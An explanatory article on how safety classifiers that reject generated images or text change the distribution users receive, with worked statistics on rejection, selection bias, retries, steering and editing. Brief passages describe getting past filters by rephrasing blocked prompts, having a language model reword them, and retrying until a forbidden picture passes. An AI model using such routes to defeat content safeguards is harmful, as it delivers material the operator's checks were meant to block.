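# How rejecting flagged outputs changes what generative models deliver

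## What happens to an output between the model and the user?

Generative AI models produce pictures and text from written prompts. In large services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a second program, called a classifier, examines each finished output, and the service withholds those the classifier flags. This output filter keeps much sexual, violent and otherwise forbidden material from users. It also changes the mix of what gets through, because classifiers flag some kinds of picture more readily than others and sometimes flag pictures that break no rule. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so a filter that wrongly withheld even one image in a thousand would withhold about 4 million a week.

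Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a swimmer climbing out of a lake at dusk. A first check finds nothing in the wording that breaks the rules, so the request goes to the image model. A classifier then checks the picture the model produces. The same request could produce a swimmer in a wetsuit or in a small bikini. The user would see the wetsuit picture, but the classifier may flag the bikini picture as sexual, in which case the user gets an error message instead.

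### Samples, scores and thresholds

An image model uses fresh random numbers in every run, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. The *model distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the model itself produces each possible output for a prompt, and each run draws one sample from it. Developers who use the models through a programming interface can see the variation directly, since one request can return several different pictures. OpenAI allows between 1 and 10 per request. For current versions of Imagen, Google's image model, Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists a maximum of 4, which is also the default.

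The classifier is also a model. It takes a picture and returns a confidence score for whether the picture belongs to a forbidden category. The service withholds the picture if the score is above a threshold and delivers it otherwise. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes this design, in which Google blocks responses whose confidence scores on certain attributes exceed a set level. Google can report scores on twelve attributes to developers, including health, politics, and religion and belief, as well as pornography and violence.

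Developers can adjust the threshold within limits. Imagen has three settings. Google Cloud describes the strictest, "block_low_and_above", as the highest safety threshold, although it has the lowest cut-off score. Under that setting, even a low score is enough for Google to withhold a picture, so the filter removes the most pictures. OpenAI's interface has a default setting, "auto", and a less restrictive one, "low". Text models have similar filters, and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains how to set the blocking thresholds for Gemini's text output.

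Every classifier misses some forbidden pictures (false negatives) and flags some acceptable ones (false positives). The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to 1,000 pictures when a filter catches 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture breaks a rule | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Picture is acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |
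| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that the filter wrongly flags, which here is 19 of 950, or 2%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged outputs that were acceptable, which is 19 of 64, or about 30%. The second share is much larger because acceptable pictures outnumber violations nineteen to one, so even a small percentage of them is a large number compared with the violations. If the company lowers the cut-off, the filter might catch 49 of the 50 violations instead of 45, but wrongly flag 95 acceptable pictures instead of 19. About two thirds of the pictures it withheld would then be acceptable.

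"Acceptable" here means acceptable under the operator's policy, which can forbid harmless things, so a filter can remove a subject from what users see even when it makes no errors. One Imagen setting blocks all people and faces, and another, the default for some versions, allows only adults. Google Cloud lists a support code for finished images in which the filter found a person or face that the developer's settings did not allow. Under the adults-only setting, a request for a family picnic could produce a picture of two parents and a baby, which the filter would correctly flag.

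### The checks in ChatGPT Images

OpenAI publishes system cards, documents that describe how it tests and safeguards a model. Two of them set out the checks around its image generator in some detail: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, though developers can still call the earlier models. A request in either version goes through the same sequence:

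1. Before the request reaches the image model, OpenAI checks it against its policies and refuses it if it fails. Text classifiers do this work in version 2.0, and checks based on a large language model do it in version 2.5.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which takes both text and images, then acts as a monitor. It examines all the text and any picture that the user has uploaded, and if it finds a violation, generation does not go ahead. Version 2.5 also analyzes the uploaded picture and the instruction together, to catch malicious edits.
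3. The image model generates a picture.
4. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks it if it violates policy.

Only the check on the finished picture is an output filter. The monitor that performs it is more elaborate than the classifier in the table. OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies, and neither card mentions a score or a numerical threshold. The difference matters little for what reaches users, because the monitor still passes some pictures and rejects others, and its training and instructions determine how it treats borderline cases. Outsiders do not know how often it rejects acceptable pictures, since the cards report how many violating images the checks catch but give no false positive rate.

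OpenAI uses the same monitor to apply a separate policy on biological risks to all inputs and outputs. It also reviews conversations afterwards for biological misuse and suspends some accounts. That review can affect who can make further requests, but it does not select among the samples a prompt has produced.

### Refusing a request and rejecting an output

A refused request and a rejected picture look much alike to the user, who receives no picture in either case, but they affect the distribution differently. A refusal depends only on the request, so it blocks every picture the model might have made in response, whether of wetsuits or bikinis, without favoring one kind over another. The check on the finished picture can reject one sample and pass the next from the same prompt, so unlike a refusal, it selects among the model's samples.

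Refusals still affect what the public as a whole sees. A service that refused every request about breast self-examination would deliver no pictures of it, even if its model could draw them. But refusals depend on how requests are worded, and anyone can test for them by sending a prompt and reading the reply.

OpenAI's test of version 2.0 gives a rough idea of how much blocking of hostile requests happens at each stage. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to elicit forbidden images and generated 3,112 pictures, of which an automated grader judged 685 to violate policy. OpenAI found that the prompt check would have caught 529 of the 685. By subtraction, the image check would have caught another 129. The prompt check comes first in the live product, so about four fifths of these 658 catches would have been refusals and one fifth rejected outputs. The split probably does not carry over to ordinary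 requests. The words "a swimmer climbing out of a lake" contain nothing for a prompt check to flag, so most wrongful blocking of such a request would have to come from the image check. The same calculation is not possible for version 2.5, because its card puts all blocked adversarial prompts that ended with no image into one category.

Google's interface reports model refusals, blocked prompts and blocked images differently. When the model itself declines, the developer usually receives a text reply and an ordinary finish code. When a filter blocks the prompt, the response includes a reason attached to the prompt, and when a filter blocks the image, the finish code refers to the image. But error messages can obscure the distinction. *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes a request for a close-up of a man named John Smith with short brown hair and a sharp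 suit, made with the filter at its most lenient setting. The developer received an error message that "all images were filtered out", but Google Cloud assigns the accompanying support code to the celebrity check on the prompt. If that table of codes applied to the version in question, the filter blocked the prompt, perhaps because of the name, and the model may never have generated an image.

### What a service can do with a flagged output

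The simplest way to handle a flagged picture is to withhold it and show an error message, a blank or a black rectangle in its place. Both ChatGPT cards describe only blocking. Statisticians call this kind of removal *censoring*, because it leaves a mark that lets someone count the missing outputs. *Truncation* removes outputs without a trace, so nobody downstream knows how many are missing.

In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the API sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested, with no field to explain the drop. If a request for six pictures returns four, the developer can see that two are missing, but a customer of the developer's app who does not know how many were requested has no way to tell.

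The service can also retry by drawing another sample from the same prompt, and show the first one that passes. The user then receives a picture and no sign that an earlier one existed. Users can do something similar by rephrasing the prompt, as the error message in the John Smith case suggested, although a rephrased prompt has its own model distribution. Software could also do the rephrasing. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes how a language model can call the image model as a tool during a conversation, and a developer could have the language model reword a blocked request and call again.

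Substitution replaces the flagged output with something else, such as a stock reply or another model's output. OpenAI offers a version of this for text. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from 2026, sometimes hinder harmless users, so ChatGPT lets them retry the prompt on a less capable model. The user chooses that substitute and knows about it, but a service could also switch models without telling anyone, and the user would mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's.

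Finally, the service can edit the picture by blurring, cropping or repainting the offending part before delivering it. The user gets most of the original picture, but the model might almost never have produced the edited version. Editing and substitution can introduce new outputs, while blocking and retrying can only pass on or withhold what the model made.

### The model distribution and the delivered distribution

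The *delivered distribution* is the set of probabilities with which users receive each possible output after all these steps. The 1,000 pictures in the table show how much it can differ from the model distribution. Suppose they are all pictures of the swimmer, 100 of the acceptable ones show a bikini, and all 19 wrong flags fall on those 100. The *acceptance probability*, the chance that an output passes the filter, is then 81% for an acceptable bikini picture and 100% for any other acceptable picture. As a result, acceptable bikini pictures fall from 10% of what the model produced to 8.7% of what users received (81 of 936).

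That is a modest change, but the lower cut-off could produce a large one. If all 95 wrong flags fell on the same 100 pictures, only 5 of them would remain among the 856 delivered, well under 1%. The false positive rate for all acceptable pictures would be 10%, which would not show that one kind of picture had almost disappeared. Because the delivered pictures have passed a filter, treating them as representative of all the model's output would be an error known as *selection bias*.

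A company can also act earlier, on the model distribution itself. *Training-time avoidance* is any change to the training data or to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) meant to stop the model from producing unwanted outputs. One form is *data filtering*, which removes flagged items from the training data before training. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to keep harmful or sensitive material, including explicit material, out of training. Another form is *redaction*, in which engineers edit a trained model so that it no longer produces a specified set of outputs.

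Further training can also change how a system responds to a forbidden request. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that reasons and uses tools before it generates a picture, and OpenAI trained it to turn violating requests into safe ones. On the same hostile prompts, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode violated policy, compared with 6.7% from the thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to that training. The grader counted violating images whether or not a filter would have caught them, so the lower rate reflects a change in what the system generated.

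A picture that the model never produces is not flagged, replaced with a blank or counted as a rejection. If few of the lake pictures that users receive show bikinis, the output filter may have removed them, the company may have trained the model to avoid them, or the training photographs may have included few of them. The delivered pictures alone are not enough to determine which, so somebody has to generate samples with the filter off and compare the two sets.

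## Which distribution is left after a filter rejects outputs?

Anyone who knows the model distribution and the filter's chance of passing each output can also calculate what users receive, without comparing samples.

### The rejection formula

Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x for a given prompt, and let a(x) be the chance that x passes the filter. A run delivers x only if the model produces it and the filter then passes it, which happens with probability p(x)a(x). Adding these products over all possible outputs gives the overall acceptance probability, A. The probabilities of the delivered outputs have to add up to 1, so the last step is to divide each product by A:

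q(x) = p(x)a(x) / A

Here q(x) is the probability that a delivered output is x.

Suppose a model draws a swimmer in a wetsuit 60% of the time, in a T-shirt 30% and in a bikini 10%. The filter passes every wetsuit and T-shirt but only half of the bikinis, so A, the share of outputs that pass, is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.95. Dividing by 0.95 gives 63.2% wetsuits, 31.6% T-shirts and 5.3% bikinis. The shares of wetsuits and T-shirts rise because rejecting bikinis reduces the total.

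The other 5% of runs deliver no picture. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) analyze an algorithm of this kind in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It draws a candidate from one of several models and accepts it with a probability that depends on how closely the models agree about it. In one attempt, the algorithm returns each output x with probability p(x)a(x) and returns nothing with probability 1 − A.

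Statisticians call q a weighted distribution. Pavithradas and Rajesh (2026), in *How to detect a biased sample using the Rényi divergence measure?*, trace the idea to Ronald Fisher in 1934 and C. R. Rao in 1965. It applies whenever some cases are more likely than others to enter a sample. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) gives the example of scientific publishing. Journals are more likely to publish studies with small p-values (results that chance alone would seldom produce), so the published literature is a weighted version of all the studies conducted.

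The formula simplifies for a hard filter, which either always accepts or always rejects a given output. Then a(x) is either 1 or 0, and q(x) is p(x)/A for every accepted output. Dividing all of these probabilities by A leaves the relative odds of any two accepted outputs unchanged. If the filter in the example rejected every bikini, users would receive 66.7% wetsuits and 33.3% T-shirts, and wetsuits would still be twice as common as T-shirts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) uses this distribution as its standard of fidelity for text that must obey strict rules, such as the grammar of a programming language. Drawing complete texts and discarding the invalid ones reproduces this distribution exactly.

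A classifier with a fixed threshold is a hard filter if it gives the same picture the same score every time. A monitor that reasons in words, like the one in ChatGPT Images, might pass a borderline picture on one run and reject it on the next. In that case the acceptance probability a(x) is between 0 and 1, and filtering can change the relative odds of two deliverable pictures.

### From single outputs to groups

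Most questions about filters concern kinds of picture rather than single pictures. Let A₁ be the share of one group's pictures that pass, and A₂ the share of another's. If the model produces the first group with probability P₁, users receive it with probability P₁A₁/A, and the same holds for the second group. Dividing one by the other cancels A:

delivered odds = model odds × A₁/A₂

In the hypothetical case of 1,000 swimmers, the model drew 100 acceptable bikini pictures and 900 other pictures, so the odds were 1 to 9. The filter passed 81% of the acceptable bikini pictures and 95% of the others. Multiplying 1/9 by 0.81/0.95 gives odds of 81 to 855, so acceptable bikini pictures made up 8.7% of what users received.

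A hard filter can change the odds between groups of pictures, even though it never changes the odds between two accepted pictures. If it rejects a larger share of one group than of another, the first group becomes less likely relative to the second.

The rule also applies to prompts. Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and the filter passes 99% of the pictures for one and 66% for the other. If the service makes one attempt per request, the first prompt will account for 60% of delivered pictures, even if the filter leaves the mix of pictures within each prompt unchanged.

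Applying the rule to a real service requires each group's acceptance probability, which published error rates only partly determine. A false positive rate covers only acceptable pictures. The acceptance probability also depends on how many of the group's pictures break a content rule and how many of those the filter misses. Two groups with identical error rates will still have different acceptance probabilities if the model produces violations more often for one of them. Someone who has measured error rates by group on a test set of photographs still needs to measure or assume how often the generator produces violations for each group.

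A more general rule covers any quantity that has an average, such as brightness or the number of people in the picture. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* (2026) states it for samples of cells. If V is the quantity of interest and W is the weight, which for a filter is the acceptance probability, then

average of V after selection = average of V before + Cov(W, V) / average of W

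Cov is the covariance, which is positive if V tends to be high where W is high and negative if V tends to be low there. In the paper's illustration, four cells have volumes of 70, 80, 100 and 110 femtoliters, with an unweighted average of 90. Giving the largest cell four times the weight of each of the others raises the average to 98.6.

For a filter, the average of W is A. If acceptance has no covariance with V, the filter does not change the average of V, however many pictures it rejects, but it can still change the spread. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the filter rejects everything more than one standard deviation from the average. The average stays at 0, but the standard deviation falls to 0.54. Checking only the average would not reveal that the filter had removed every unusual case.

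### A bell curve with its upper end cut off

Classifiers usually reject outputs at one end of a scale. To illustrate the effect with numbers, suppose a classifier's scores for a model's pictures follow a standard normal distribution, and the filter rejects every picture that scores above 1. (These units are chosen for convenience, since real confidence scores usually run from 0 to 1.)

The area under the curve to the left of 1, A, is 0.841, so the filter rejects about 16% of the pictures. The mean of the accepted scores is minus the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by A, or −0.242/0.841 = −0.288. Their variance is 1 − 0.288 − 0.288² = 0.630, so their standard deviation is 0.79. The delivered pictures' scores are therefore lower on average and less spread out than the scores of all the pictures the model generates. Below the cut-off, the curve keeps its shape but is taller by a factor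 of 1/0.841.

The example can be extended to a model that draws summer and autumn scenes equally often. Autumn scenes have the scores just described, and summer scenes have the same spread but a mean of 0.5, because swimmers wear less in warm weather. The filter applies the same cut-off to both. It passes 84.1% of the autumn scenes but only 69.1% of the summer scenes, because more of the summer scores are above 1. The summer pass rate is 0.82 times the autumn rate, so the summer share of delivered pictures falls from 50% to 45.1%.

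The filter makes no error specific to summer scenes. If the operator's policy forbids exactly those pictures that score above 1, it makes no errors at all. The loss comes from an ordinary difference between two averages, which a single threshold turns into a difference in pass rates. The effect grows as the threshold becomes stricter:

| Filter rejects scores above | Autumn scenes that pass | Summer scenes that pass | Summer share of delivered pictures |
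| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 45.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 29.6% |

The calculation would give the same result if summer scenes showed no more skin than autumn ones but the classifier scored them half a point too high. Users would receive the same pictures, but the operator would be making a mistake rather than enforcing a policy. Telling the two cases apart requires judging the pictures without relying on the classifier.

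Filtering also shrinks the score difference that caused the loss. Before filtering, summer scenes scored 0.5 higher on average than autumn scenes. Among accepted pictures, the summer mean is −0.01 and the autumn mean is −0.29, a gap of 0.28. Someone who studied only the delivered pictures would therefore underestimate the original difference.

### The smallest change, by one measure

Rejection discards some outputs and rescales the rest. A company that wanted to avoid the same outputs could do it in other ways, for instance by always delivering a wetsuit. To compare the options, one needs a measure of how far a new distribution r has moved from the model distribution p. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

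KL(r||p) = Σ r(x) log( r(x) / p(x) )

For each output, the formula takes the logarithm of its probability under r divided by its probability under p, then averages these logarithms over the outputs of r. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if r ever produces something that p never does. KL(r||p) and KL(p||r) are usually different.

Exact rejection by a hard filter has the smallest KL divergence from p of any distribution that avoids the rejected outputs. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, prove this for language models, and the argument is short. Let r be any distribution that produces only accepted outputs. For those outputs q(x) = p(x)/A, which means that p(x) = A·q(x). Putting this into the definition gives

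KL(r||p) = Σ r(x) log( r(x) / (A·q(x)) ) = Σ r(x) log( r(x) / q(x) ) − log A

The term with A comes out of the sum because the probabilities r(x) add up to 1. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of r from q, so

KL(r||p) = KL(r||q) − log A

The term −log A comes from excluding the rejected outputs. It is the same for every r and grows as the filter rejects more. The other term, KL(r||q), is zero if r equals q and positive otherwise, so q is the only minimizer.

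In the swimmer example, if the filter rejects all bikinis, A is 0.9 and exact rejection gives a divergence of −log 0.9, or 0.105 in natural logarithms. If the company instead replaced every bikini with a T-shirt, users would receive 60% wetsuits and 40% T-shirts, and the divergence would be 0.115. If it delivered only wetsuits, the divergence would be 0.511.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a single step of text generation, in which a filter rules out some of the possible next words. The result is a good reason to treat rejection as the baseline for other methods, but it depends on several conditions and does not mean rejection is harmless.

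The theorem compares only distributions that avoid the same rejected set, so it can't be used to judge whether that set was well chosen. A filter that rejects every picture of a mastectomy scar and a filter that rejects an equally common kind of gore have the same A, and therefore the same KL divergence. If the rejected pictures make up 1% of what the model produces, that divergence is only about 0.01, even though a whole subject has disappeared.

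Exact rejection also doesn't account for usefulness. If the accepted outputs for a prompt are mostly poor, it preserves their proportions, and users might be better off with a distribution further from p. Einbinder and colleagues point out that changing a model's output can harm helpfulness, coherence and style, none of which a safety score measures. Their paper also describes a method that rewards a high average safety score and penalizes KL divergence, rather than forbidding some outputs outright. The best solution then raises and lowers probabilities gradually according to the score, with no cut-off.

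The choice of measure also matters. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that exact rejection has a total variation distance of 1 − A from the model distribution, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1 − A. But other distributions can be just as close by this measure. For example, turning every bikini into a T-shirt gives a distance of 0.1, the same as rejecting the bikinis. KL in the reverse order, KL(p||r), is infinite for every distribution that excludes something the model can produce, so it cannot rank those distributions.

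The theorem also requires a hard filter, one that always accepts or always rejects a given output. If a filter passes half of all bikinis at random, bikinis are not in the rejected set, so the distribution closest to p that avoids the rejected set is p itself. By this standard, the filter has changed the distribution without any benefit. The result also does not automatically apply to a model retrained on accepted outputs. Lee and colleagues, who use the theorem to choose training data, note that KL divergence alone does not determine how well the retrained model performs.

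### Blanks and silent gaps

The rejection formula gives the same q whether or not users can see that outputs are missing, but visible gaps affect what anyone can infer. *Consistent Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Mixing Distribution* (2025) distinguishes censoring from truncation for a hard cut-off. Under censoring, accepted outputs keep their original probabilities, and a single mark, such as a blank, has the remaining probability, 1 − A. Under truncation, the accepted probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. One of the paper's examples of truncation is estimating how many words Shakespeare knew, since the words he knew but never wrote down leave no gaps in the plays.

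In the earlier example of 1,000 swimmers, the filter withheld 64 pictures, and users received 81 acceptable bikini pictures. If each withheld picture left a blank, an observer would know that between 0 and 64 of the blanks were acceptable bikini pictures. Such pictures therefore made up between 8.1% and 14.5% of everything the model drew, and the true figure was 10%. Without the blanks, the observer would not know whether the filter had withheld 64 pictures or 64,000, so the 81 could be nearly all the acceptable bikini pictures the model drew or a tiny fraction of them. James Heckman (2023) explains in *Definition of Samples* that infinitely many original distributions are consistent with a truncated one.

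Medical researchers face both problems. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring*, describe a hypothetical study of heart transplants that enrolls patients starting three years after their operations. A patient who enrolls and later loses touch with the researchers is censored, because the records still show that the patient existed and survived at least that long. A patient who died in the first three years is truncated, meaning that they never enter the data. A standard statistical model that treats the enrolled patients as typical substantially overestimates how long the transplanted heart will last for some patients. This is selection bias, and a larger study with the same enrollment rule would reproduce it.

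### Links between unrelated features

Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated features. This is called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician who described it in 1946. He noticed that two unrelated diseases can appear linked among hospital patients, because having either disease makes a person more likely to be in the hospital.

A filter can create a correlation between two features of pictures that the model generates independently. Suppose a model draws half its swimmers in bikinis and half in wetsuits, and draws half of each group in close-up and half from a distance. The filter rejects 80% of the bikini close-ups and passes everything else. Out of every 100 pictures generated, users receive 5 bikini close-ups and 25 of each of the other three kinds. Close-ups therefore make up half of the delivered wetsuit pictures but only 17%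 (5 of 30) of the delivered bikini pictures. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the model had learned to draw women in bikinis from a distance, but the pattern comes entirely from the filter.

The normal example illustrates the size of the effect for a less selective filter. Suppose two independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, contribute equally to the classifier's score, and the filter again rejects the top 16% of scores. Among accepted pictures, the features have a correlation of −0.23, because a picture with a high value on one feature usually needed a lower value on the other to pass.

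If the chance of passing a filter is one factor for clothing multiplied by another for framing, features that were independent before filtering stay independent. For example, a filter that passed 50% of bikinis regardless of framing would make bikinis rarer without linking them to distant framing. A filter that adds up several signs of a violation and compares the total with a threshold does create a correlation, because the effect of clothing on the chance of passing then depends on the framing.

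### Working back to the model distribution

Statisticians have been trying to correct for selection since at least 1760, when Daniel Bernoulli studied smallpox, according to *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (2026). Bernoulli wanted to know how well inoculation worked, but his data left out people whom smallpox had already killed. Whether an analyst can correct for selection depends on what they know about the selection, the original distribution or the missing cases.

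If the acceptance probabilities a(x) are known, reweighting can correct for the filter by counting some outputs more heavily to offset those it removed. Heckman, who credits the idea to Rao, shows that the right weights restore the original distribution. For a filter, the weight is 1/a(x). In the opening example, the filter passed half of the bikinis, so each delivered bikini counts double. After rescaling, this turns the delivered shares of 63.2%, 31.6% and 5.3% back into 60%, 30% and 10%. But if the filter rejects every bikini, reweighting cannot recover their share because there are none to count.

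An analyst who does not know the acceptance probabilities can sometimes use the shape of the original distribution instead. *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (Liu, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that recovers a normal distribution, in any number of dimensions, after a single straight cut at an unknown position has removed part of the data. The algorithm uses skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. A full normal distribution has a skewness of 0, while the accepted scores in the autumn example have a skewness of −0.59. Each position of the cut produces a different skewness, so the analyst can tell from −0.59 alone that the cut was one standard deviation above the original mean.

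No such shortcut exists for pictures, because nobody knows in advance what shape the distribution of a model's pictures should have, and a classifier's boundary is unlikely to be a single straight cut. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that the original distribution cannot be fully recovered if the accepted set is unknown and can take any form, even when that distribution is normal. Tests that only detect whether selection occurred also rely on prior assumptions. Pavithradas and Rajesh's test requires the analyst to specify the suspected weighting beforehand, and its critical values assume a particular family of distributions. Zilberstein and colleagues find that their method recovers the true effects of patients' characteristics if a large registry supplies the general pattern of survival, but that it can fail if the truncated data must also supply that pattern. For an image generator, a batch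 of unfiltered samples would serve the same purpose as the registry.

Heckman's own method uses information about the missing cases. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (*Econometrica*, 1979) applies it to women's work, where economists observe wages only for women who have jobs. Suppose that having children makes a woman less likely to take a job but has no effect on the wage she could earn. The mothers who do work will tend to be those with unusually good offers, so children will appear to raise wages, which is an example of Berkson's paradox.

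In Heckman's correction, the analyst first uses data on all the women, including those without jobs, to estimate each woman's probability of working. The analyst then uses that probability to calculate how far selection should have shifted the unexplained part of her wage, and adds the result to the wage equation as an extra variable. The calculation uses the same ratio of height to area that gave 0.288 for the autumn scenes. The correction assumes that the unexplained influences on working and on wages follow a joint normal distribution, and the results can be sensitive to that assumption.

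The first step needs a censored sample. With data on working women alone, Heckman could not have estimated the probability of working from the sample itself. A developer who receives a blank for each rejected picture, by contrast, knows which prompt led to it and can estimate how the acceptance probability varies with the wording. But the prompt is usually all the developer knows about the missing picture. If "a swimmer climbing out of a lake" produces 64 blanks in 1,000 attempts, the developer can calculate A for that prompt, but not how many of the missing swimmers wore bikinis.

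## What changes when the system retries, substitutes or filters word by word?

The calculations so far assume that each request gets one attempt and that the user receives a blank or an error message if the filter rejects the result. A service can also try again, edit the picture, send the request to another model or check a text while the model is still writing it. These responses change the distribution of delivered outputs even when the model and classifier stay the same.

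### Retrying until something passes

Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and the acceptance probability is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Out of 100 requests for each, a service that leaves blanks delivers 90 pictures for the first prompt and 50 for the second, so the second prompt's share of delivered pictures is 35.7% (50 of 140). A service that redraws until a picture passes delivers 100 for each, which restores the share to 50%. Redrawing takes more computing time, because a prompt with acceptance probability A needs 1/A attempts on average, or about 1.1 for the first prompt and 2 for the second.

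Retrying does not change the skew among the pictures delivered for a single prompt. Each attempt draws from the same model distribution and faces the same filter, so the first picture to pass follows the rejection formula. In the earlier swimmer example, where the filter rejects half of the bikinis, bikinis make up 5.3% of delivered pictures with or without retries. But retries replace the blanks left by rejected pictures, which turns censoring into truncation.

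Retrying can also help someone who wants forbidden pictures. Suppose 90% of the model's pictures for a hostile prompt break a rule, and the filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable pictures. A single attempt delivers a forbidden picture 9% of the time, an acceptable one 9.8% of the time and a blank the rest of the time. If the service retries until a picture passes the filter, the user gets a forbidden picture 48% of the time.

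### When the retries run out

A service has to stop somewhere. If it makes at most K attempts, and each is an independent draw, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − A)^K. For the two prompts above, a few attempts recover most of the lost balance:

| Maximum attempts | First prompt: no picture | Second prompt: no picture | Second prompt's share of delivered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
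| 1 | 10% | 50% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 43.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.1% | 49.2% |

Kalai and colleagues include the limit in consensus sampling, their method of accepting outputs on which several models agree. The algorithm openly abstains after R failed rounds, and the chance of abstaining has the same form as (1 − A)^K. They tested it with two ordinary sources of pictures and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Their set-up implies that each round has about a one-half chance of accepting a picture, so the algorithm should abstain on 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of prompts with limits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 rounds. Over 30 prompts, it abstained on 37%, 23%, 10% and 0%. These differences from the expected rates are within sampling error, and the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number.

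The limit on rounds, R, also matters for safety. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest sources (here, the safest two). Raising R reduces abstention but weakens that guarantee.

The formula for K attempts fails if the attempts are not independent. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives developers an example from a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026. If they resend a request that the model's classifiers have blocked, it is blocked again because the offending content is still in the conversation. An average acceptance probability can hide this problem. Suppose half of the requests use a wording that always passes and the other half use one that never does. The average is 0.5, so the formula predicts that 12.5% of requests will remain unanswered after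 three attempts, but half of them will.

### DALL·E 3's steered second run

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 retried in a different way. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that harmless prompts, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in a park, sometimes led an early version to draw suggestive pictures, especially of women. When the output classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system ran the same prompt again. DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During those steps on the second run, the system used the racy-image classifier to steer the picture away from anything likely to trigger it.

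Users therefore received a mixture of two distributions. Let s(x) be the probability that a steered run produces picture x, and suppose the service delivers every steered picture. Then

delivered probability of x = p(x)a(x) + (1 − A)s(x)

The first term covers pictures that passed on the ordinary run, and the second covers the replacements. Suppose steered runs for the swimmer prompt produce 80% wetsuits and 20% T-shirts. Since the filter flags 5% of ordinary runs, users receive 64% wetsuits, 31% T-shirts and 5% bikinis. Plain retries would give nearly the same mix, at 63.2%, 31.6% and 5.3%. But if the filter flagged half of the pictures for some prompt, half of what users received would come from steered runs. Any side effect of the steering, such as a change in poses or people's apparent ages, would then be common.

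On prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy pictures, OpenAI found that the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time. That figure measures what the steering removed and can't show whether the replacements differed in other ways. Some of the replaced pictures probably broke no rule, because the final classifier had a false positive rate of 10.4% on one of OpenAI's test sets, down from 22.3% for the earliest version. The rate in ordinary use may have differed.

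### Editing the flagged picture

A service can also repair the flagged picture instead of drawing a new one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model that looks at a finished picture and its prompt, reasons in words about whether the picture is safe, and edits it if necessary. The model can repeat this over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two filters that check prompts and two that check pictures, using GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to judge which pictures were really safe. I2P and SneakyPrompt are collections of harmful prompts, while OVERT consists mostly of harmless prompts that look harmful. The false positive rates were:

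| Method | I2P | SneakyPrompt | OVERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentGuard (checks prompts) | 29.32% | 24.69% | 16.75% |
| GuardT2I (checks prompts) | 0.78% | 1.23% | 0.83% |
| LLaVAGuard (checks pictures) | 16.93% | 15.00% | 10.47% |
| ImageGuard (checks pictures) | 37.67% | 30.86% | 31.42% |
| SafeEditor (edits pictures) | 0.35% | 0.00% | 0.13% |

The last row measures something slightly different from the others. Zhang and colleagues counted SafeEditor as rejecting a picture only if it still had not accepted the picture after three rounds of editing. Needlessly changing a safe picture once and then accepting the result did not count as an error. The figures are therefore good evidence that SafeEditor rarely withholds safe pictures, but they don't show how often it alters them. SafeEditor also learned from GPT-4o's judgments, which may have given it an advantage in a test that GPT-4o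 graded.

In a separate test on harmful prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image model, editing raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3% to 94.4%. A standard score for how well pictures match their prompts fell slightly, from 33.6 to 32.6. Attractiveness scores rose with more rounds of editing, so the edits changed more than safety.

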